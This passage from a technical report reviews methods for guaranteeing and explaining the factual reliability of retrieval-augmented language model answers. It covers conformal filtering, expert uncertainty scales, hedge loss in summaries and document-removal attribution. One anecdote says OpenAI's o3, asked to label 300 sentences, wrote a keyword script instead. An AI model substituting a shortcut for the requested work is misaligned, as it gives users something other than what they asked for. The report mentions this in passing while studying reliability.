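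The operator then sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th smallest. With $n$ labelled answers and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the rank to take is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest threshold is 0.72, the system deletes every claim that scores 0.72 or less from all future answers.

A new answer also has a threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. The chance that it is no higher than 0.72, the 90th smallest of the old thresholds, is therefore 90 in 100. If it is no higher, deleting at 0.72 removes every incorrect claim.

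Stricter targets need higher thresholds. This table uses invented thresholds and a new answer whose three claims have the same scores as before.

| Target for answers without errors | Rank among the 99 | Threshold | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80th | 0.55 | Ferry and year |
| 90% | 90th | 0.72 | Ferry |
| 95% | 95th | 0.88 | None |

The method needs only nine labelled answers for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the rank is larger than the number of labelled answers, so the system can guarantee the target only by deleting everything.

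### What the 90% refers to

Mohri and Hashimoto proved that

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. If the operator labelled 99 questions about bridges and users start asking about tax law, the proof no longer applies.

Even when the 90% guarantee does apply, it is an average over cases. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The system could give error-free answers to 98% of the easy questions and 82% of the hard ones and still meet its target. A reader with a hard question would then face an 18% risk of error, nearly twice the 10% that the target suggests. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li) proposes a threshold that varies with features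 of the question to reduce this problem.

The average also runs over all the sets of labelled answers that the operator might have collected, but an operator has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, the true long-run rate will usually be between 84% and 95%. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation when they repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The results were close to the target on average, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, although part of that spread must come from the small size of the test halves.

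*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the target also applies to whole answers, not to the share of claims that are correct. *CiteGuard* instead limits the share of accepted claims that are unsupported. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a set of claims for checking against Wikipedia, it cut that share from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. Limiting this share is a weaker guarantee, because a system could meet the limit with one unsupported claim in every ten-claim answer.

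### Returning several answers

A system can return a set of possible answers instead of deleting claims, and guarantee that the set will usually include a correct one. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for RAG. The search may miss the right passage, and the model may answer wrongly even when given it, so TRAQ divides the permitted error between these two failures. An operator who accepts a 10% error rate might allow 4% for retrieval and 6% for generation.

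For retrieval, TRAQ uses labelled questions to set a similarity threshold that the right passage will pass at least 96% of the time. The model then answers the question 30 times from each passage that passes. TRAQ groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and scores each group by its share of the 30. It keeps the groups whose scores pass a second threshold, set so that the correct answer will pass at least 94% of the time when the model is given the right passage. The final set combines the answers kept from all the passages. It can miss the correct answer only if retrieval or generation fails, so it does so at most 4% + 6% = 10% of the time.

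Any division of the 10% gives the same guarantee, but some divisions produce smaller sets. TRAQ tries different divisions on separate labelled questions and picks the one that produces the smallest sets. Its sets were 16.2% smaller on average than those of a simpler version of the method.

For the bridge, TRAQ might return 1931 and 1932. A larger set of answers indicates more uncertainty. The set also shows the reader the alternatives, unlike a system that deletes the year. Even a set with one answer can be wrong, though, and the target doesn't determine how often that happens, because it covers sets of all sizes together.

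Li and colleagues tested TRAQ with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on three general question sets and one biomedical set. They set targets from 50% to 90% and report that TRAQ met them. But they used only questions where the search put the right passage in its top 20 and the model could produce a correct answer in 30 tries. The proof requires both conditions, and real questions often won't meet them. If a search finds the right passage for 80% of questions, a 90% target guarantees a correct answer for 72% of all questions.

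C-RAG (2024), by Kang and colleagues, calculates an upper limit on a whole system's risk of bad answers under given settings, but it doesn't check individual claims. An operator can use the limit to compare settings before choosing one.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested deletion on GPT-4 without any documents, using 50 questions from each of three sets. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim. On requests for short biographies, about a quarter of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors. Deleting low-scoring claims raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, deletion raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about as much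 and removed a tenth of the claims.

In one example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. In another, a reply that listed four people called John Estes kept only the blues guitarist. The remaining text was correct, but readers could no longer tell that the name was ambiguous.

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted the method to answers from retrieved documents and called the result Conformal-RAG. It scores a claim $c$ in the answer to a question $x$ by comparing vectors:

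$$R(c) = \max_{j}\; \mathrm{sim}(x, d_j) \times \mathrm{sim}(c, d_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is a retrieved document and sim is the similarity between two texts. If a document has a similarity of 0.6 to the question and 0.8 to the claim, the claim's score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, unless another document gives it a higher score. If all the products are negative, the score is 0.

At an 85% target on the biographies, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims, while a version that relied on the model's own knowledge removed 86.8%. Feng and colleagues note that a model given documents makes fewer false claims to begin with, so some of this difference probably comes from the answers rather than the scoring.

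The score measures whether a claim is on the same topic as a document, not whether the document supports the claim. An archive entry that gives 1931 as the bridge's opening year is probably about as similar to "the bridge opened in 1932" as to the correct claim. The guarantee holds for any score, but a score that can't separate correct claims from incorrect ones forces a higher threshold, so the system deletes more correct claims. An operator with a vetted library could use a better score, for example one that combines a support checker's output with the reliability of the source.

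Filtering claims by their similarity to the question can also remove the wrong ones. One medical question asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. At a 75% target, the threshold was 0.257, so Conformal-RAG deleted the claim that no exact waiting time is specified, which scored 0.231. It kept the claim that the British health service considers it usually safe to take the drug with a small amount of alcohol, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues present this as a success because the deleted claim was true but less relevant. A patient might disagree, since the deleted claim was the one that expressed uncertainty.

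Conformal-RAG can also set a separate threshold for each topic, so that good results on easy topics can't offset poor ones on hard topics. On five groups of medical questions, it came close to the target in every group. This requires labelled cases for each topic and a way to tell which topic a new question belongs to.

### How much is left after filtering

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose filtering removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the remaining 40 contain a false claim. The system has met its 90% target, but a quarter of the answers that readers see contain a false claim.

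Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied this problem using biographies, Natural Questions and mathematics problems. They gave the model a reference text that contained the information it needed, so search errors could not affect the results. Besides the usual success rate, they measured how many answers had at least one claim left after filtering, how many of those were free of errors, and whether the filtered answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. At high targets, many answers were empty or had too little information to be useful, and on the biographies, filtering with every scoring method they tried removed a large share of the true claims.

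They also compared ways of scoring claims:

- On biographies, a small support checker that compared each claim with the whole reference text did as well as language models that stated their confidence in the claim, or better. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.
- Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Scores improved with size in the Llama family, got worse in the Qwen family and showed no pattern in the SmolLM family.
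- Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several replies helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence made no consistent difference.
- Language models scored claims better when they had the reference text, even though the model that wrote the answer had already used it.

Chen and colleagues say the small checker reduces computation by a factor of more than 100. But they estimate that a single run takes $1.44 \times 10^{13}$ operations for the language model gpt-oss-20b and $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ for the checker, a factor of about 29. Averaging five replies from the language model, as they did in some tests, would raise the factor to nearly 150. With either factor, the checker is the obvious first choice for a library of factual texts.

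### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The assumption of exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. Chen and colleagues set thresholds for answers written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using either labelled answers from the same model or the labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With thresholds based on the GPT-4 answers, the share of error-free Qwen3-4B answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Some support checkers still met the target, but only by deleting many true claims, and they did worse when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a small Llama model. An operator who switches to a new language model therefore needs to label new answers, which is a burden when developers release new models every few months.

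In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible errors written by GPT-5-nano, keeping only errors that the model judged it might have made itself. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. On mathematics, even replacing 10% caused a steep drop.

When Chen and colleagues added false claims to the labelled cases in the same proportion, the results returned to the target, but many more answers were empty. When they added too few, the results stayed below the target. The test is harsh, since a model's error rate rarely rises this much so suddenly, but a batch of bad documents in the library could have a similar effect. An operator wouldn't know in advance how many false claims to add.

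The search program can also break the assumption, as Geissler, Carella and colleagues found in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026). They used conformal prediction to filter passages before the model saw them. They set a threshold meant to let through 90% of the correct passages, using the scores of correct passages in the top ten search results. Questions for which the search found no correct passage therefore had no effect on the threshold. Such questions still come up in use, so the labelled cases don't represent them.

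The table shows results for six of the 13 datasets. If the method works as intended, the filter should keep at least one passage for roughly 90% of questions.

| Dataset | Questions with at least one passage left | Answers rated consistent, no filter | Answers rated consistent, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97.9% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
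| EManual | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

FinQA and TAT-QA contain financial questions, for which the keyword search often failed to find the right passage. Filtering made the answers to these questions much worse, probably because it removed useful passages that had low scores. The first column is a convenient warning sign because an operator can calculate it without labelling new cases. But a figure near 90% doesn't prove that the filter works, because it includes any passage that gets through, right or wrong.

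Conformal prediction guarantees a 90% chance that a correct passage will be accepted. Geissler and colleagues at one point describe this in reverse, as a 90% chance that an accepted passage comes from the right source. Suppose a search returns 100 correct passages and 400 wrong ones, and the filter accepts 90 of the correct ones and 200 of the wrong ones. The filter has met its target, but only 31% of the accepted passages are correct.

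### Guaranteeing evidence on both sides

A filter that checks only for support will hide disagreement between sources. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives the reader one list of passages that support a claim and another of passages that contradict it. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, the newspaper articles should appear in the first list and the archive entry in the second.

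A support checker gives each passage a support score and a contradiction score. Labelled claims are used to set a threshold for each score, and the passages that pass form two lists, one supporting the claim and one contradicting it. With a 90% target, if the search found a valid passage of one kind, the list for that kind will include at least one valid passage at least 90% of the time. If the search found valid passages of both kinds, both lists will include one at least 80% of the time.

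The main test used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. The count is 40,625 in one revision and 40,627 in another, and the method put each revision in the correct list.

| Target | Support list includes a valid passage | Contradiction list includes a valid passage | Average length of support list | Share of support list that is valid |
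|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 4.87 | 33.2% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 3.26 | 44.5% |
| 80% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 2.03 | 56.6% |

The method met every target, but most of the passages in the longer lists don't support the claim. At the 90% level, a reader gets about three passages, one or two of which are useful. That may be fine for a fact-checker who will read them all, but the lists aren't suitable as citations. With a weaker support checker, the list at the 90% level roughly doubled in length, to 6.71 passages, and included a valid passage 87.7% of the time. As with TRAQ, longer lists indicate more uncertainty, but here the length also depends on how good the checker is.

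A fixed threshold picked with hindsight needed almost as many passages (3.07 compared with 3.26) for about the same success rate. Conformal prediction finds a suitable threshold without looking at the test cases, but it doesn't improve the scores themselves.

Results on FEVER were worse. With a 90% target, the support list included a valid passage 83.3% of the time and the contradiction list 81.5%. With an 80% target, the contradiction list reached only 67.3%. The labelled claims also came from FEVER, so a change of dataset can't explain the shortfall. Jenkins and Cardei suggest that claims about different Wikipedia pages vary in difficulty. At the 90% target, shuffling the claims raised the support average to 88.6%, but the contradiction average reached only 83.6%. If they had shuffled the labelled and test claims together, the two groups would have been exchangeable and both averages should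 have been close to 90% or above. The contradiction average was well below that, so either the groups came from separate parts of the dataset or something else went wrong.

Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small test of a complete system with 60 questions. The model's answers contained 194 claims, and the search found no supporting passage for 176 of them. Many of these 176 claims were remarks by the model about missing context. When the search did find valid evidence, the lists included it in 17 of 18 cases for support and 35 of 36 for contradiction. But the guarantee doesn't cover the verdicts that the system also gives on each claim. The system labelled 54.5% of the claims without a supporting passage as supported. It did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence on either side.

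A guarantee about evidence that the search has found does not cover cases where the evidence is missing, so an operator has to test for those separately. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a system to detect when its library lacks the evidence to answer a question.

### Who decides what counts as correct

All these guarantees depend on the labels, and researchers define "correct" in very different ways. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that rule, "in 1932" would be correct if the reference answer were "in 1931", because one of the two words matches and the overlap is 0.5. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand after checking them with Google, and also accepted subjective statements, which nobody can check.

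Labelling by hand is slow, so Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims using the reference answers and the retrieved documents. Their guarantee assumes that these labels are right. Chen and colleagues tested a similar assumption by having two graduate students label 200 claims that GPT-5-nano had also labelled. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (73.0%). Disagreements about claims matter more when judging whole answers, because one incorrect claim makes the whole answer incorrect. If disagreements on different claims were independent, the students would agree on all the claims in a five-claim answer only about 21% of the time.

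Even perfect agreement would not show whether a claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto call an answer correct if it follows from a reference, which could be a Wikipedia page or everything Google can find. In this report's terms, that is support. If the labeller checks the bridge answers against the newspapers, 1932 counts as correct and 1931 as an error, and similar mistakes will pass the threshold in future.

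How much the guarantee can weaken depends on how often the reference is wrong. Suppose that at least 90% of filtered answers agree fully with the reference, and that the reference is wrong about something in 5% of the answers. Then only 85% of the filtered answers are guaranteed to be true, because in the worst case all of the reference's mistakes fall in answers that the system counts as correct. The guarantee would be almost useless for the office-holders in the 2016 Wikipedia, because most of the entries in question were out of date by 2018.

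An operator can avoid this by checking the labelled answers against better evidence than the library contains, such as original records or the judgment of specialists. Checking every answer this way would be too expensive, but conformal prediction requires only a hundred or so checked answers. The system can still score new claims against the library, and the threshold will reflect how often the library is wrong, at least until the library's documents, the questions or the model change.

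## Do models pass on the uncertainty that experts state in the sources?

Suppose the archivist wrote that the bridge "probably" opened in 1931, having inferred the year from a photograph. If a system answers "1931" and cites the archive, it presents an inference as a fact. Many documents in a vetted library contain similar qualifications, and some expert bodies rate the certainty of each conclusion on a fixed scale. These ratings can be more useful than an outsider's rating of the whole source, because they come from people who examined the evidence for a particular claim. A system can use them only if it finds them, interprets them correctly and includes them in its answer.

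### Three rating schemes

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales for stating uncertainty in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. For the first scale, confidence, report authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". No formula determines the level from these judgments, so authors may assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. The second scale, likelihood, gives probability words a numerical range. "Likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%.

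The guidance warns against reading confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or 90%. A missing rating can also be informative, because authors may leave out the confidence level when they give a likelihood and their confidence is high or very high, and they may state findings backed by overwhelming evidence as plain facts.

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, which rates the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. According to Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, the rating in a review expresses how certain one can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one. Trials start at high and observational studies at low, as NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, an Australian guide, explains. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

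- a risk of bias in the studies
- conflicting results that nobody can explain
- indirectness, meaning that the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that some results went unpublished

They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

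One of the handbook's examples concerns antiviral drugs for avian influenza. The evidence started with a high rating because good randomised trials had shown that the drugs work against seasonal influenza. The guideline panel thought that the avian virus might respond far less to the drugs, so it lowered the rating two levels for indirectness, from high to low.

The doubt comes from applying the trials' results for seasonal influenza to avian influenza. The trials may fully support the claim about seasonal influenza, and that claim may be right, so a figure for the trials' reliability would not capture this doubt. The doubt doesn't mean that the trials were poor or that the drugs probably fail against avian influenza. It also doesn't settle whether doctors should use the drugs, because GRADE rates evidence and recommendations separately, and a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-quality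 evidence.

The third scheme, ICD 203, applies to US intelligence reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set it out in the directive *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must use a fixed set of probability terms, in which "likely" means 55–80%. They also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment and explain the causes of the uncertainty. To avoid confusion, they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

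ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, based on factors such as the age of the information, the source's access to it, possible bias and the risk of deliberate deception. The 2007 version of the directive followed a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate used confidence language without explaining it. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project on RAG and ICD 203, reports that current RAG systems often can't rigorously assess or convey the uncertainty in their sources.

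### Can a model recover the experts' ratings?

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models can tell how confident the IPCC's authors were. The dataset, which the same researchers had introduced in *ClimateX* (2023), has 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each of which originally ended with a confidence level in brackets. The researchers hid the level in 300 test sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high.

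| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| Small classifier trained on other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% |

The keyword program came about by accident when the researchers gave o3 all 300 sentences at once and it eventually wrote a short script instead of labeling them. The script chose "high" for sentences with words such as "very likely" and "low" for those with words such as "unlikely". The script contained no information about the climate but was still more accurate than the three people. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 24 more sentences right than the script, so much of its success without search could also come from the wording.

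Almost all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, mainly on sentences rated low or medium. Some of this is unavoidable, because "low" is the lowest rating, so any wrong answer about a sentence rated "low" is too high.

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens.

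The paper also applies the same test to health ratings from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which has classified 1,053 substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.2% with the maximum amount of reasoning. The paper gives no result with search for this set.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, meaning agreement with the experts' ratings. That conclusion is too strong for accuracy on the climate sentences, where the model was as accurate with the longest reasoning as with none. They also tested reasoning length on only one model. Still, their results give some reason to doubt that a model can work out the experts' confidence just by reasoning for longer.

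### Did search find the evidence or the answer?

Models did far better with search, and Lacombe and colleagues take this to show that models mostly lack access to evidence, not the ability to judge it. But the test sentences come word for word from published reports, where the confidence level appears right after the sentence. The dataset is also public, and the paper doesn't describe any step that kept it or the reports out of the search results.

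*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes this problem in tests of search agents. An agent may find pages that reveal the test's name, the question's source passage, or the answer itself. In ClimateX, the source passage includes the answer.

A rough calculation shows that copying could explain the whole improvement. Suppose that search finds the labelled sentence for a share $f$ of the questions and the model copies the label. On the other questions, it does as well as it did without search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro,

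$$0.893 = f + (1 - f) \times 0.487$$

which gives $f \approx 0.79$. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose best accuracy without search was 45.0%, also gives 0.79. So if search found the label about four times in five, copying alone would produce both results. This doesn't prove that the models copied, but they would not have needed to judge any evidence to score this well.

The high agreement is also suspicious because IPCC authors can assign different confidence levels to the same evidence. A model that judged the evidence independently would probably disagree with them fairly often, but with search, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on only about one sentence in nine. Lacombe and colleagues didn't test how often climate experts would match the published labels, which would have been a useful comparison.

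A better test would block the IPCC reports, the dataset and any page that quotes them, and give the model the studies that the reports cite. An easier check would be to count how often the label appeared in the search results.

Good lookup is still valuable with a vetted library, because the system should find a panel's existing rating of a claim instead of making up its own. But these results are no reason to trust a model's rating of a claim that no panel has assessed.

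### What happens to limits and hedges in a summary

After finding a passage, a model usually rewrites it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They classified a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

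- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group. The summary left out the dose, the comparison and the length of the trial, and included a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion.

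Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries had one. The accuracy request was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Extra generalised summaries per 100, simple request | With accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
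| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. They haven't tested this explanation.

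The paper also compares the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they generalised. The paper says the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalisations, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in shares. For example, Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, while the share of generalised conclusions rose from 20% to 89% on a simple request.

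The measure also counts some very small changes. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved a result from the past to the present tense, in all eight combinations of model and request. One model changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats to "does not", which is a much smaller fault than inventing a safety claim. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. Still, a summary should keep the limits that the researchers chose, particularly because laypeople, scientists and language models can interpret unquantified statements differently (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025, *Generics in science communication*).

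A summary can keep the word "may" and still overgeneralise, so this test doesn't show how often models drop hedges. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured that more directly, by comparing how certain a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. Most of the models made claims sound more certain. With scientific texts, most of the change happened in the first rewrite, but with medical texts the tendency to increase certainty grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. This growth matters for systems that summarise search results, summarise the summaries and then write an answer. Instructions to the model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

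The two studies disagree about whether it helps to set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this setting. In their data, it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that picking tokens this way consistently increased the distortion of certainty. Both may be right, because a setting could preserve the scope of a claim and still remove its hedges, so an operator should test for both overgeneralisation and lost hedges.

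*LLM or Human?* (2026) mentions work by Tang and colleagues in which models sometimes overstated medical evidence and sometimes made it vaguer than it was.

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models released in 2026. Newer models tended to do worse on it, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, although the 2026 results on hedges suggest that the general problem remains.

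Formal ratings are easier to preserve than ordinary hedges. Lacombe and colleagues extracted the IPCC labels with a simple text pattern. An operator could do the same when adding documents to the library, store each rating with its sentence, and have a program print it unchanged beside the answer. The archivist's "probably" has no fixed format, so the operator would have to check whether the answer keeps it.

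### Combining ratings from different schemes

A question may draw on several sources that use different schemes to rate their conclusions, and the same word can stand for different probabilities in each. This table gives the narrowest standard term that each scheme would use.

| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
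| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

If a model copies "likely" from an intelligence report into an answer about the climate, a reader who knows the IPCC scale will take it to mean at least 66%, though the analyst may have meant 55%. A program can prevent this misreading by printing the source's numerical range next to the word.

Confidence ratings are harder to convert because they aren't defined by numbers. "Low" also means different things in GRADE and in IPCC reports. GRADE starts evidence from observational studies at low, and randomised trials of the whole planet are impossible. Applied mechanically to climate science, GRADE's starting rule would give a low rating to many findings in which the IPCC has high confidence because several independent lines of evidence agree.

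The IPCC has had this difficulty within its own reports. In its fourth assessment, one working group mostly used likelihood and another combined likelihood with confidence (IPCC, *Annex A*, 2010). In *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, Jebeile and Drouet (2014) describe combining assessments of different kinds of uncertainty as difficult.

Later research rarely settles a finding clearly enough to count it as right or wrong. This makes it hard for an operator to turn the levels into probabilities the way they could with support scores, by counting how often past findings at each level held up. It is safer to report each rating with the name of its scheme than to average the ratings.

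The system also has to attach each rating to the right claim. GRADE rates each outcome separately, and the overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that matter most to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. If the evidence is rated high for survival and low for a serious side effect that also matters to the decision, the overall rating is low. A model that attaches this overall rating to the claim about survival makes that claim look much weaker than it is.

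### Strong evidence for a small effect

An evidence rating doesn't measure the size of the effect. In one of the handbook's examples, high-quality trials showed that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of people with a certain type of advanced lung cancer by a few months on average. The chemotherapy also causes harm, so a panel may recommend it only weakly despite the quality of the evidence.

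The handbook's example of testosterone treatment for erectile problems is the reverse. Three small trials suggested a large improvement of 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.3. The largest trial had reported its result only as "not significant", without figures that the reviewers could use, so they lowered the rating. In an alternative version of the example, the reviewers obtain the missing data. The estimate falls to 0.8 and is no longer statistically significant, but they no longer lower the rating for missing results. (The handbook prints the new interval as 0.05 to 1.63, which would be significant, so the lower figure has probably lost a minus sign.)

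Adding the missing data improves the evidence but makes the treatment look worse. If a system reported only the increased confidence in the evidence, readers could easily conclude that testosterone looked more promising. A single probability has the same problem unless it refers to an exact claim, because "testosterone helps at least a little" can be much more probable than "testosterone helps by 1.3 standard deviations". An answer about the lung cancer treatment should therefore give the few extra months, the harms and the high rating together, so that patients can see that the benefit is well established but small.

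## Can sources explain why an answer is uncertain?

A GRADE rating explains why a panel of experts doubts a claim. A language model's confidence in the same claim may be reduced for a different reason, or not reduced. Suppose a system has the archive entry and both newspaper articles in its input and answers, with 80% confidence, that the bridge opened in 1932. A reader who asks for an explanation could be asking three different questions.

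| Question | Explanation for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Which text supports the claim? | Both newspaper articles give 1932. |
| Which text did the model use? | The model relied on the newspaper articles. Without them, it answers 1931. |
| Why is the model unsure? | The archive entry gives 1931. Without it, the model's confidence in 1932 rises to 95%. |

Anyone can check the explanation about support by reading the articles, but this can't confirm the other two explanations, which are about the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer or uncertainty. If the model had learned "1932" in training and would give that year without any documents, the articles would still support the claim, but attributing the answer to them would be unfaithful.

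### Removing documents to see what changes

The obvious way to find out which text a model used is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. This table shows invented results for the bridge.

| Documents in the input | Probability that the model answers 1932 |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 |
| All except the first newspaper | 0.80 |
| All except the second newspaper | 0.80 |
| All except the archive entry | 0.95 |
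| Archive entry only | 0.05 |

Removing one newspaper article makes no difference, because the other still gives 1932. Someone who tested one document at a time would conclude that neither article mattered, although the answer depends almost entirely on the pair. Removing the archive entry makes 1932 more probable, which is good evidence that this entry caused the model's doubt.

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, RAGE, that handles redundant documents by testing combinations of them. It removes each document alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until the answer changes. For the bridge, removing any one of the three documents would leave the answer at 1932, but removing both newspapers would change it. RAGE can also start with no documents and look for the smallest group that produces the answer, which here might be a single newspaper.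 Together, the two searches would show that the model needs at least one of the newspapers to answer 1932, but either one is enough. Twenty documents have more than a million combinations, so RAGE tests the most relevant ones first and stops after a set number.

RAGE also changes the order of the documents. In one example, Rorseth and colleagues asked a model to pick the best tennis player among Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, using documents that ranked them by different measures. The model picked Federer, who led the ranking by match wins in the first document. When RAGE moved that document to second place, the answer changed to Djokovic. In another example, the model named the wrong US Open champion whenever the most recent document moved towards the middle of the input. When reordering the documents changes the answer, the uncertainty doesn't come from their content. Rorseth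 and colleagues demonstrate RAGE on an old 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, and don't measure how often reordering changes answers.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove texts at random instead. Their method usually treats each sentence of the input as a separate text. It leaves out a random selection of sentences, computes how probable the original answer is without them, and repeats this with other selections. It then gives each text $i$ a score $w_i$, chosen so that the scores of the texts in the input add up to roughly the log-odds of the answer:

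$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

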